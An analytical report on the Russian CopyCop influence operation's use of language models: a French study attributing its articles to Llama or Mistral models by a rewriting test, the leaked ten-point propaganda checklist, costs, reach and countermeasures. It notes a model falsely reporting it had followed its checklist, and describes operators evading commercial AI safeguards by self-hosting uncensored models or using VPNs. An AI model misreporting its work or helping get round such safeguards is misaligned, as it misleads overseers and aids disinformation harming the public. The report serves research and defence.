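The researchers started from the CopyCop sites that VIGINUM and Recorded Future had exposed in 2025 and downloaded the French articles they could still reach. They collected 2,646 articles from 84 sites posing as news outlets, covering 1 December 2024 to 1 December 2025. Sites were disappearing while they worked, so the collection includes only articles that were still online and isn't a random sample. Half of the sites contributed 25 articles or fewer.

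For comparison, the researchers used 2,385 articles by human journalists from 12 press sources over the same twelve months. The articles came from SIPA Ouest-France, a press group that employs several of the researchers and whose main newspaper is among those the Russian operation has impersonated. The researchers chose articles on subjects close to CopyCop's, using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The match is rough, and several topics still appear mostly in one of the two sets of articles.

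### Leaked text on 50 sites

To find leaked model text, the researchers had another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, read every CopyCop article and label anything suspicious. It flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the total, and at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. Each flagged article got one label:

- **Commentary (115 articles):** the model remarks on its task, for example by noting that the original article doesn't mention Macron.
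- **Persona (81 articles):** the model claims to be a specialist, usually an "expert with over 30 years of experience".
- **English (42 articles):** English words or whole English summaries appear in a French article.

These counts are approximate, because the researchers didn't check Qwen's labels against a human reader's. The persona cases come mainly from one website. The English cases are the weakest evidence. One is an invitation to get the latest posts by email, which looks like the standard sign-up line that blogging software adds to a page. Another, "Toutef however", is much harder to explain without a language model, because it starts the French word *toutefois* and finishes in English.

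Without the English cases, 196 articles remain, or 7.4%. Linvill and Warren had found leaked text in under 1% of DCWeekly's rewritten stories in 2023, when the site was probably using an OpenAI model. A rise this large fits Recorded Future's theory that the operators had switched to a clumsier, uncensored model. But the two teams counted differently, and the operators may also have given the model longer instructions by 2025, which would leave it more to comment on.

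### The ten-point checklist

The most revealing leak is at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. Under the heading "Instructions Checklist", the model went through its instructions and reported on each. In paraphrase, it had to:

1. extract the article from the source page
2. rewrite it in French
3. make it different while keeping its substance and the people in it
4. leave out any mention of other media
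5. condemn Macron
6. condemn Zelensky
7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership
8. dwell on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them
9. speak well of Putin
10. not write about anyone the source doesn't mention.

There is hardly any stronger evidence of machine writing than this. It also shows what the operators wanted, which no statistical test could. However, the list is the model's version of its instructions, and the operators may have worded them differently. For example, the fifth point reads "Condemn Macron/Mercredi", which may not be what the operators wrote, since *mercredi* is French for Wednesday.

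The model's report on its own work is also partly false. It describes the article as condemning Macron and quotes the words "we firmly oppose" as proof, but in the article those words refer to conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears. The report also lists economic criticism alongside the criticism of Macron, but the article contains none. The article does praise Putin, for his "clear-sighted and objective vision". It then more or less starts again under a second headline.

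Such sloppy work is to be expected from a small model given ten instructions, some of which conflict. For example, it is hard to condemn Zelensky and praise Putin in a story about Epstein without writing about people the source doesn't mention.

The article repeats antisemitic rumors about Maxwell and the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, but it also contains repeated warnings not to blame Jews in general and calls for solid evidence. These passages fit less well with an uncensored model. *Propaganda Forensics* treats them as a familiar trick of the genre, a show of fairness that lets the writer pass on the rumor, but they could also reflect caution that developers trained into the model. An uncensored model may keep some of that caution even if it rarely refuses requests, so a single article can't show whether the model was uncensored.

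### Do the other articles follow the checklist?

Only one article contains the full list. The researchers compared the two collections on features that the instructions should affect, to see whether the operators had used similar instructions elsewhere.

| Instruction | What the researchers measured | Press articles | CopyCop articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the article and make it different | Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | Nearly 10% |
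| Don't mention other media | Share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders | Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| The same | Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Dwell on French economic problems | Negative tone | Lower and steady | Higher and rising towards the end |

A program calculates the objectivity score by counting two groups of words. The first group is names, dates, numbers and certain vague but factual terms, and the second is evaluative words and first-person pronouns. The score is the first group's share of the total, so a score of 0.55 means that about 55% of the counted words were in the first group.

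The differences are real, but most would probably exist without the checklist. Any partisan site is likely to use more loaded language than a regional newspaper. The fourth instruction bans mentions of other media, not quotations from politicians or witnesses. The sentence overlap fits its instruction poorly, because a model told to make each article different should produce less overlap. The operators may have posted the same output on several sites.

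The rising negativity is stronger evidence, because an article should get angrier as it goes on if a model rewrites a neutral story and then adds the required criticism. One article quoted in the study ends up blaming Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening an "already critical economic situation". The researchers didn't test the instructions about Putin and about people the source leaves out.

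The paper's claim that the leaks confirm a fixed set of instructions "applied systematically across the dataset" goes too far. The 115 commentary cases show that instructions of this general kind were common, but not that every site used these ten, and 34 of the sites had no detected leaks.

### How the rewriting test works

No model name appears in the leaks, so the researchers needed another way to test Recorded Future's claim. *RAIDAR* (Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a method of detecting machine-written text by having a language model rewrite it, since language models tend to change human writing more than machine writing. A model writes by generating likely words, and another model's text already consists mostly of words it might have generated.

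The French researchers applied the method in five steps:

1. They had a candidate model rewrite an article.
2. They counted the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the original into the rewrite. This number is called the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance.
3. They converted it into a similarity ratio, which runs from 0 for completely different texts to 1 for identical ones:

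   similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

4. They repeated this with seven different rewriting instructions and averaged the ratios.
5. They compared the averages for CopyCop's articles with those for the press articles.

In an invented example, the original sentence is "The government ignored the thefts.", which has 34 characters, including spaces and the full stop. If a model changes it to "The government has ignored the thefts.", it adds four characters to make 38, and the similarity is 1 − 4/38, or 0.89. If the model writes "The government has completely ignored the recent thefts.", it adds 22 characters to make 56, and the similarity is 1 − 22/56, or 0.61. Under this method, a text with ratios like the first counts as more likely to be machine-written than one with ratios like the second.

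Icard and colleagues predicted from this that if one of the suspected Llama models had written CopyCop's articles, it would change them less when rewriting them than it would change the press articles. With seven models, seven instructions and about 5,000 articles, the test required nearly a quarter of a million rewrites and 668 hours on powerful graphics processors. That amount of computing explains why they didn't try more models.

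### Five of the seven models fit the prediction

The test included both uncensored models that Recorded Future had named, Dolphin and Lexi. The researchers also tested Meta's unaltered Llama 3.1, which they mistakenly describe as a third candidate from Recorded Future's report, probably because the report itself confuses Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. The other four models, which nobody had suspected CopyCop of using, were included for comparison.

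| Model | Family | Changed CopyCop's articles less than press articles? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama | Yes |
| dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b | Llama, uncensored | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored | Llama, uncensored | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral | Yes, with the largest gap |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Mistral | Yes |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen (Alibaba) | No significant difference |
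| Gemma-2-9B-it | Gemma (Google) | No, it changed them more |

The study shows each model's average ratios only in a chart, but it gives the results of the statistical tests. For six of the models, a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two collections scored alike. For Qwen, the probability was 13 in a thousand, which didn't meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were running seven tests.

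The researchers conclude that the results support the Llama 3 identification, since all three Llama models behaved as predicted and two of the unsuspected models did not. They also see signs that CopyCop used Mistral models, since both Mistral models fit the prediction. They suggest that the Llama and Mistral families may share a signal, in which case the test can't single out either family.

The strength of the claim varies within the paper, as it does in Recorded Future's report. *Propaganda Forensics* states in its introduction that the test supports the hypothesis that Llama 3 models "were most likely used", but in its results section it states only that the results are "consistent with" Llama's involvement. The second wording is much closer to what the test found. If the size of the gap did show which model wrote the articles, the best guess would be Mistral.

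The gap is also small. Averaged over the seven models, an article's source, CopyCop or the press, explains only about 2% of the variation in the scores. With 5,000 articles, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, but the scores of the two collections must overlap heavily, so the test couldn't reliably show whether a language model had written any one article, let alone which model.

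### Why a small change doesn't identify the author

The main difficulty is that Mao and colleagues designed the method to detect machine writing in general. They present it as an advantage that the detector doesn't need the model that wrote the text. In most of their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, whatever model had written the text.

Their results also show that a strong signal doesn't point to the author. They measured detection with F1, a score that combines how many machine-written texts a detector catches with how often its alarms are right, and that reaches 100 for a perfect detector. When GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, the detector scored higher on text by Llama 2 than on text by GPT-3.5 itself in all three of the areas tested:

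| Text written by | Computer code | Restaurant and shop reviews | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 88 | 82 |
| Llama 2 | 98 | 89 | 98 |

Someone who took the strongest signal as a sign of authorship would have concluded from these figures that GPT-3.5 wrote the Llama texts.

The three Llama models might well have produced the same result if an entirely different model had written CopyCop's articles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Llama model would pass the test 95% of the time if a Llama had written the articles and 80% of the time if something else had. Seeing it pass should then make a reader who was 60% sure of Llama only slightly more confident, at 64%.

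The results for Gemma and Qwen are less informative than they seem. The researchers take them as consistent with CopyCop not having used those models. But the leaks make it clear that a model of some kind wrote many of the articles, and by the method's general logic, the Gemma and Qwen scores should also have indicated machine writing. Gemma gave the opposite result, so something besides authorship must affect the scores.

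Gemma's result could be due to the topic, the length of the articles or how well a given model handles French. Quotations might also matter, since the press articles contain nearly three times as many. A model that tends to leave quotations unchanged would change those articles less, regardless of who wrote the rest. Whatever caused Gemma's result may also have widened or narrowed the gaps for the other six models.

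*Propaganda Forensics* reports no control experiment. The researchers could have had each of the seven models write a few hundred French articles and then run the same test on them. If the Llama models changed Llama's articles less than they changed Mistral's or Gemma's, a result like the one for CopyCop would be evidence that Llama wrote the articles. If they changed all machine-written articles by about the same amount, the result would show only that a machine wrote them, which was already clear.

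### Instructions, subject and later editing

Mao and colleagues found that scores could differ considerably depending on the wording of the rewriting instruction, and that no single instruction worked best for every kind of text. The French study used seven instructions, all in French, which asked the model to revise, polish, rewrite, refine or improve the text, to make it more fluent with few changes, or to shorten it without losing information. Averaging over them makes the result less dependent on any one wording, but it also mixes quite different tasks. A request to shorten a text will cut a long-winded article more than a tight one, whether or not a machine wrote it.

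*Learning to Rewrite* (2024) reports that the amount of change separating human from machine writing often differs between kinds of text, so a detector tuned on one kind can fail on another. Icard and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing news with news, but they acknowledge that their two collections still differ in topic, tone and purpose as well as authorship. The method is also weak on news, where it scored 60 in the original experiments, its lowest result among six kinds of text.

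The source text and any later processing could also affect the test. CopyCop's articles are mostly reworked press stories, so some human wording may have survived in them. If the operators passed an article through a second model or a translation program, the test would at best identify the last one used. Instructions can also hide machine writing from this type of detector. When Mao and colleagues told the model to write in a way that would evade their detector, its score on computer code fell from 95 to between 26 and 34, though training the detector on more varied examples restored most of the loss. CopyCop's operators published their model's checklist, so they are probably not taking such precautions, but their everyday instructions could shift the scores unintentionally.

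### How well other methods identify a model

In *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewriting a text can identify its source. They collected over 73,000 news texts, some from The New York Times and the rest by six models, which included versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, the same four families as in the CopyCop test. Each candidate model rewrote a text, and the method attributed the text to the model that changed it least. The method was right 5% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among six models.

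The follow-up by Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Counter Turing Test*, reports the same figure, but as an F1 score averaged over the six models. That makes more sense, because a method that named the same model every time would score 0.048, close to the reported 0.050. Probably one or two of the models edit everything lightly and so win nearly every comparison.

The CopyCop test has a better design because it compares each model's treatment of CopyCop's articles with the same model's treatment of press articles, so any general tendency to edit lightly cancels out. The 5% is therefore not the test's error rate. Nobody has measured that rate, and the closest thing to a trial of the idea failed completely.

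Other methods can do much better under favorable conditions. The 2026 paper reports a contest in which 11 teams tried to identify the source of texts from the same collection, using software they could train on more than 7,000 examples from each model. The best team reached an F1 of 0.95 out of 1, the middle one 0.57 and the worst 0.19. The six models included both Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, so software can tell these two apart, at least in English news written to a standard recipe.

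*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that existing methods for identifying which model wrote a text often perform substantially worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and on newer versions of the models they were trained to recognize. An influence operation presents both problems, since its instructions are secret and its model may be missing from the training examples.

Models from the same family are especially hard to tell apart by their writing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests whether software can tell which of two such models wrote a text. For the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the methods were right between 56% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An article's style is therefore unlikely to confirm Recorded Future's view that CopyCop used the smaller version of Llama 3.

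Dolphin and Lexi are even closer in one way, because they are the same size and both come from Llama 3. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuned variants of a model often produce text with overlapping statistical patterns. The rewriting test couldn't separate them either, since both passed. The unaltered Llama 3.1 also passed, so the test provides no evidence that CopyCop's model was uncensored, which was half of what Recorded Future claimed.

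The same paper suggests improving the odds by judging many texts together. A method that is right 60% of the time on one article can be very reliable over a thousand, as long as its mistakes are random and a single model wrote all the articles. With 2,646 articles, CopyCop is a good candidate for this.

But mistakes in identifying models are often systematic. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), five leading models tried to name the source of texts by 34 models from 11 companies. The three best attributed almost every text by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Testing more Kimi texts would not have corrected this error. The researchers link it to public reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers.

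The first versions of Dolphin learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, so a test of style could point to those instead of the model Dolphin was built on. *Who's Behind the Text?* describes a method, ATLAS, that may help with this problem. ATLAS learns how each family of models writes and estimates which family would be most likely to produce a given text. It identified the teacher of every distilled model the researchers tried, although they already knew the answers.

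### Do the French results apply to CopyCop's American sites?

All the articles in the French study are in French, but the leaked date that Recorded Future relied on came from a site aimed at Americans. The two sets of sites probably share some methods. The checklist is in English even though the article is in French, so the operators may well have used English instructions for every country.

But the same instructions can be given to different models. Someone who runs Ollama can keep several models on one machine and use a different one for each language. Mistral would be a sensible choice for French; Icard and colleagues used a larger Mistral model to label the articles' topics because it follows French instructions well. CopyCop might therefore have used Mistral for its French sites and Llama for its American ones, in which case both Dougan's remark about Llama and the French result would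 be right.

The Mistral result has other possible explanations. The operators could have changed models during the year the articles cover. They could also have used one of the Mistral-based Dolphin models, which the researchers didn't test. Or the Mistral models may be better than the others at detecting machine-written French. This last explanation doesn't require an extra model in CopyCop's system, and the published results can't rule it out.

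Comparing the scores by site and by month would be an easy first check, because a change of model might show up as a sudden shift. Others can try this because the researchers have put the CopyCop articles online, though copyright prevents the researchers from sharing the press articles.

For a stronger test, investigators could give the checklist's ten instructions and a set of real news stories to Dolphin, Lexi, several Mistral models and a few unlikely ones, then train a classifier on the output, as the contest teams did. They could also compare the leaks. The researchers think a model's recurring habits would identify it more efficiently than rewriting would, and CopyCop's operators have left more than 200 examples.

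## What the operations gained from running their own models, and what it cost them

The best measurements of what a language model did for CopyCop date from 2023, when DCWeekly was probably using a commercial service, so they show what propagandists gain from having a model at all. There is much less evidence about what they gain from running it themselves. Most of that evidence suggests that running their own model protected CopyCop's operators against losing their tools, rather than making their propaganda better or more widely read.

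### What a language model did for DCWeekly

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, examined 22,889 articles that DCWeekly published between April and November 2023. On 20 September, the site had switched from copying stories to rewriting them with a model, so the researchers could compare its articles from before and after the switch.

After the change, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had slumped in the two months before the change, so the researchers made the estimate more cautious by using the busier months before the slump as their baseline. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation could have changed at the same time.

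The model most likely raised output by giving the operators more stories to choose from, since having it rewrite a story was no quicker than copying one. When they were copying, they needed sources that already had the right slant, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit. With a model, they could take a story from a more mainstream outlet and add the slant themselves, or translate one from Russian state media. They also used the model to score stories for importance, which may have saved them some reading.

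The articles' subjects also changed. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases persisted after the researchers controlled for articles about the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have wanted more crime stories or just got them by switching to Fox News.

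Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a more diverse range of topics, but their main measure doesn't quite show this because it measures variety within articles. They calculated each article's entropy, which is zero if the article deals with a single topic and rises as it mixes in more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but a site with 28 articles on 28 different topics would still score zero if each article kept to its own. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site's range widened.

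The researchers surveyed 880 American adults to test whether quality had suffered. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and showed each participant material from only one of the two periods. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with the claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. The site's credibility differed by only 0.012 between the two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

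So DCWeekly could publish far more without readers trusting it less. But readers in the survey found the copied articles just as credible. The routine news was there to make the site look real, and the plagiarized articles had already made it look real enough. Wack cautioned in an interview for Dolan's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (2025) that the results come from one campaign and may not apply to others.

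The researchers identify the model as OpenAI's GPT-3, based on the credit line that Linvill and Warren had found. Whichever model it was, none of these gains can have come from Dougan's server, because the data end in November 2023, months before the server reportedly started working.

### What self-hosting added

The best-supported gain is continuity, since Dougan reportedly asked for the server after his sites had trouble reaching Western AI systems. According to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), Storm-1516 was still one of the most active Russian operations that July. However, the network had kept publishing through the trouble in spring 2024, apparently without the server. Self-hosting protected the operation against losing access to those systems, but nobody outside it knows how much it needed that protection.

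The secrecy of a private model had limited value. OpenAI has described in detail what other propagandists asked ChatGPT to do, and no company could have written such a report about a model on Dougan's machine. But CopyCop's operators accidentally published some of their instructions, including a ten-point checklist. Investigators also found most of the network through domain registrations, shared servers and email accounts, which a private model does not hide. Recorded Future lists at least 43 throwaway email addresses that the operators used to register French sites.

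Avoiding refusals also seems to have helped only modestly. In January 2025, months after the server reportedly began operating, Dougan was still complaining that no model was very good at amplifying Russian news. If he had an uncensored model by then, it hadn't solved his problem. Removing refusals makes a model comply with more requests, but it doesn't remove the slant that comes from training on mostly Western text.

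Unaltered models may be compliant enough for much of this work anyway. *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, by Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, reports tests in which four such models wrote 11,520 political replies, many in the voice of far-left or far-right characters, without a single refusal. Requests for false news stories are a harder test, but Recorded Future thinks people at the CGE, and sometimes Dougan himself, prepared CopyCop's invented stories.

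### How much money does a model save?

According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week in 2016. DCWeekly published just over 100 rewritten stories a day, or more than 700 a week. Rewriting Fox News stories is easier than inventing memes and fake personas, but a model could clearly save money on staff.

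Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to estimate how much. He considered short social media posts and assumed that a person checks the model's drafts and throws out the bad ones. The two costs to compare are:

- **by hand:** wage ÷ posts per hour
- **with a model:** (wage ÷ (speed-up × posts per hour) + running cost) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

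The speed-up is how many times faster a person can get and review a draft than write a post. Musser took wages and workloads from job ads and news reports about Russian troll farms, speed-ups from studies of programmers, and running costs from the prices AI companies charge.

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 | $5.47 |
| Posts written by hand per hour | 5–25 | 15 |
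| Speed-up from reviewing instead of writing | 2–10 | 6 |
| Running cost per draft | $0.0006–0.024 | about $0.01 |

At the midpoints, a post written by hand costs $5.47 ÷ 15, or about 36 cents. Reviewing a draft costs $5.47 ÷ (6 × 15), or about 6 cents, and running the model adds 1 cent. If three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs about 9 cents. The propagandist saves 27 cents a post, or $2.7 million over ten million posts.

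Musser drew values at random from the ranges 10,000 times and got an average saving of $3 million, with 95% of the results between $430,000 and $9.4 million. On average, a model starts to save money once a quarter of its drafts are usable.

All of this applies to any model, whoever hosts it. Self-hosting matters once an AI company starts looking for propagandists and closing their accounts. Musser assumed that each closure takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the propagandist's only alternative is writing by hand, he gives up on the model only when the company has at least roughly a 4% chance of catching him on each draft. At lower rates, opening new accounts is still cheaper than paying writers.

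A propagandist who uses a commercial service can switch to an open-weight model. Suppose that 70% of the open model's drafts are usable, against 75% for the commercial service. At the midpoints, the open model's posts cost about 0.7 cents more each, or $67,000 over ten million posts. The company can't impose a larger cost than that, because the propagandist would switch. Musser's own estimates are higher and aren't very consistent. He gives under $250,000 for an open model that is 90% as good as the commercial one, but $740,000 for the case of 70% against 75%, where the gap is narrower. All of these estimates are far below the $3 million saving.

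CopyCop's operators spend even less on labor than Musser assumed, because they evidently don't read most of what they publish. Their remaining cost is the fee for using a model. At the highest price Musser quotes, $0.00006 per token (a word or part of one), generating a 600-token article would cost less than 4 cents. A hundred thousand such articles would cost $3,600, excluding the smaller charge for processing the original articles. Nobody has published what the server cost, but saving on fees would have been a poor reason to rent an apartment for it.

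Dougan hoped for a more Russian model, and Musser's results suggest that asking TASS for articles to fine-tune a Llama was a fairly sensible idea. Fine-tuning an open model for $600 pays off after 130,000 or 250,000 posts, depending on which of two similar examples in the paper you use. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million pays off only after about 410 million posts.

### Hundreds of sites, few of them used

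Recorded Future says CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. The company had found 94 before Germany's election in February and at least 200 more by September. A group of sites posing as a fact-checking organization published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before. A model makes this kind of expansion easier, but the operators didn't take much care over it, and several of the new sites still had their template's default name, "The World Times".

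The total is somewhat inflated. Recorded Future counts at least 141 French sites, but more than 30 of the about 140 entries on its published list are mirrors, copies of one CopyCop site placed under the address of another. There are probably closer to 100 distinct French sites. The total also seems to include a few domains that Recorded Future attributes to Dougan's freelance work.

NewsGuard (2026) reached a similar number using a different method. In March it announced that it had found 3,006 "AI content farms" and linked 358 of them to Storm-1516. NewsGuard counts a site as a content farm if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-generated text without clearly disclosing it and if an average reader would take it for the work of human journalists. Software from Pangram Labs finds the sites, and NewsGuard's analysts check them. The real number of content farms is probably much higher because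 detection is imperfect, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*.

Running many sites does not guarantee a large audience. By September, only six of the 35 American sites that CopyCop registered in January 2025 had carried one of the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. They may be spares, since the operators tend to leave a site alone until they need it for a story. But an unread website costs very little to run, so the operators had little need to make every site useful.

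### What actually spread

Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It ranks influence operations by how far their messages spread. In category one, a message stays within one community on one platform. In category three, it spreads through several communities on several platforms. In category four, mainstream media pick it up, and in category five, celebrities or politicians repeat it. In category six, it leads to a policy response or violence, or calls for violence.

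Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four and have reached category five. The obvious example of category five is the story about Zelensky's yachts, which members of Congress repeated in 2023, well before the server existed. The scale measures spread, so a high category doesn't mean anyone believed the story or changed their vote.

The stories that spread widely were mostly invented and backed by some kind of fake evidence. In November 2025 the operation copied the New York Post's gossip section to claim that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025), which draws on NewsGuard's research, reports that the story got 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts. Those views, about 3,900 per post, were of the posts, not of the fake website.

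A few such stories are enough to have an effect. Maitland and Lee (2025) counted only 24 false claims about the war that Storm-1516 created and spread in 2025, compared with 15 spread by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik together (*400 and Counting*, a NewsGuard report). Meanwhile, the network was publishing thousands of machine-written articles, but Recorded Future (2024) had already found that social media users rarely shared the ones on its new sites.

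A comparison with another Russian network also suggests that an operation's reach doesn't depend on its volume. Recorded Future thinks Portal Kombat, which republishes Russian propaganda on hundreds of sites, probably produces more than CopyCop, but singles out CopyCop as the network whose stories consistently reach a wider audience.

Sympathetic influencers seem to account for much of the difference. Recorded Future found two of them sharing articles from a related Russian front with identical wording, within 20 minutes of each other. This is good evidence that somebody coordinated them, but not that anybody paid them, which Recorded Future doesn't claim. The operation also relies on deepfakes and staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers, some of which involve AI, but not the kind that rewrites news articles.

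The articles are still useful because they make a site look established when an invented story appears on it, and they may also help get chatbots to repeat such stories. NewsGuard tested ten leading AI models in July 2024 and found that they repeated Storm-1516's claims 31.75% of the time, according to Lawfare. Some chatbots didn't recognize sites such as the Boston Times as propaganda. A chatbot that searches the web can also treat a claim as well confirmed because it appears on many sites. But chatbots were already repeating the operation's claims in July 2024, when the new server had barely started work, if it was running at all.

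### Errors, hardware and a sponsor

Recorded Future describes CopyCop's methods as "broadly unchanged" in 2025 and lists self-hosted models among several "marginal improvements". It thinks the local model is probably a handicap, and that uncensoring the model may have caused errors such as the failed requests for structured output.

Uncensoring may not be the only reason models miss instructions. Olejnik asked his four unaltered models, three of which had between 24 and 30 billion parameters, for replies of about 300 characters. When the models answered an original post, between 3% and 25% of their replies were within 20% of that length, depending on the model. This is a harsh test, because language models are generally poor at counting characters. Even so, a small model given ten instructions at once will probably miss some of them.

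The errors have done CopyCop little harm with its audience. Two other Russian networks spread the Silver City News story about a planned Russian retaliation, even though the model's notes were still attached to it. The errors have mainly helped investigators, giving them proof that a model wrote the articles and a written record of the operators' aims. Establishing either from the articles' style would have taken much longer.

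Dougan reportedly lobbied for a powerful server, but the 8-billion-parameter model that Recorded Future thinks he runs would fit on a good consumer graphics card. He may have needed the extra power for images and video, or he may be running a larger model. If he needs only the small model, he could replace both the server and the model in an afternoon with a new computer and a free download.

Dougan would have more trouble replacing his sponsor. The GRU's reported funding makes the operators dependent on people who can give them orders or lose interest in them. Its payments for the server also became evidence, which the US Treasury cited when it sanctioned the CGE. A commercial subscription would have exposed his requests to an American company, but he wouldn't have needed money from Russian military intelligence to pay for it.

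### Are small models persuasive?

Machine-written text has apparently contributed little to CopyCop's reach so far. This could change if small models become good at persuading people, and there is some evidence that they can be.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that included a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the size Recorded Future connects with CopyCop. According to Olejnik's summary, further training for persuasiveness made this model as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o in several settings, and sometimes more so. Packing a conversation with information was the most effective technique. The more persuasive models were also less accurate, which would matter less to propagandists than to most other users.

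That result doesn't apply directly to the known cases. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations, whereas CopyCop publishes articles and the political bots on X never answered anyone who replied to them. The gain also came from special training, and nobody has shown that Dougan has trained a model. An operator who trained a small model and used it to hold conversations could get much more from it than any of the operations found so far.

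### Restrict access or look for campaigns?

Olejnik thinks it is too late to rely on restricting access to models. He argues that governments and platforms should focus on detecting campaigns, tracing who runs them, and disrupting the accounts and other infrastructure they use.

He bases this on an experiment with four models that run on ordinary hardware: Qwen3-30B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser. He gave each model eight personas, such as a sarcastic far-right character and an empathetic moderate, and 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In one condition, the model replied to the original post. In the other, it replied to the comment the original poster had found most convincing, so it had an argument to answer.

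Qwen3-30B then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the persona's style, tone and political stance. It also flagged replies from the far-left and far-right personas that were intense and clearly reflected the persona's ideology.

| Result | Replying to the original post | Answering an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Average match with the persona, by model (1–5) | 3.9–4.2 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Share of far-left and far-right replies flagged as extreme, by model | 42–64% | 69–85% |

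The choice of persona mattered much more than the choice of model. If that holds generally, withholding one model achieves little, because an operation can use another with similar results.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Qwen graded its own replies as well as the other models', and no human checked the grades. Olejnik tested whether the models stayed in character but didn't try to measure whether they persuaded anyone. The three models whose sizes are public are all at least three times as large as the ones Recorded Future suspects CopyCop of using.

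His proposal for detection is less well supported than his case against restrictions. He suggests looking for accounts whose views and manner stay unusually consistent across topics. But he didn't compare the models with real people, many of whom are also consistent in this way.

Even a good test for accounts run by models could flag mostly real people if such accounts are rare. Suppose a hypothetical platform has a million political accounts, 1,000 of them run by models. A test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the real people would flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. More than nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to real people, so the platform would need other evidence, such as signs of coordination, before removing any accounts.

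The main argument for keeping restrictions is that many propagandists don't choose the cheapest or safest option. Musser calls such operators "sticky" and suggests that ease of use may influence them more than a model's abilities. The Chinese groups that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT fit this description well, since they could have downloaded DeepSeek or Qwen for free. Olejnik writes that no confirmed state actor had been seen running a significant operation on a company's hosted model, because secret work can't safely depend on one. DCWeekly is a fairly clear counterexample to this claim if it used GPT-3, as Wack and colleagues believe.

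Restrictions on commercial services also make more sense against small campaigns. Someone who wants a few thousand posts will probably prefer a commercial service even if it sometimes closes their account, because setting up their own model isn't worth the trouble. An operator who does leave may end up with a clumsier tool and make more visible mistakes, as Recorded Future thinks CopyCop did.

None of this would stop a group with a technically capable operator and a state sponsor. For such groups, Musser saw more promise in watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output that identify its source. They would have to be built into open-weight models in a way that fine-tuning couldn't remove, and in 2023 he called it an open question whether that was possible. Watermarks also wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

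Detection hasn't stopped CopyCop either. Researchers have repeatedly exposed its sites since 2023, and the operators have replaced them each time. New sites cost them almost nothing, with or without their own model. The influencers and social media accounts that spread the story about Cosby's townhouse to millions of people would be harder to replace, so platforms could probably disrupt the operation more by acting against them.
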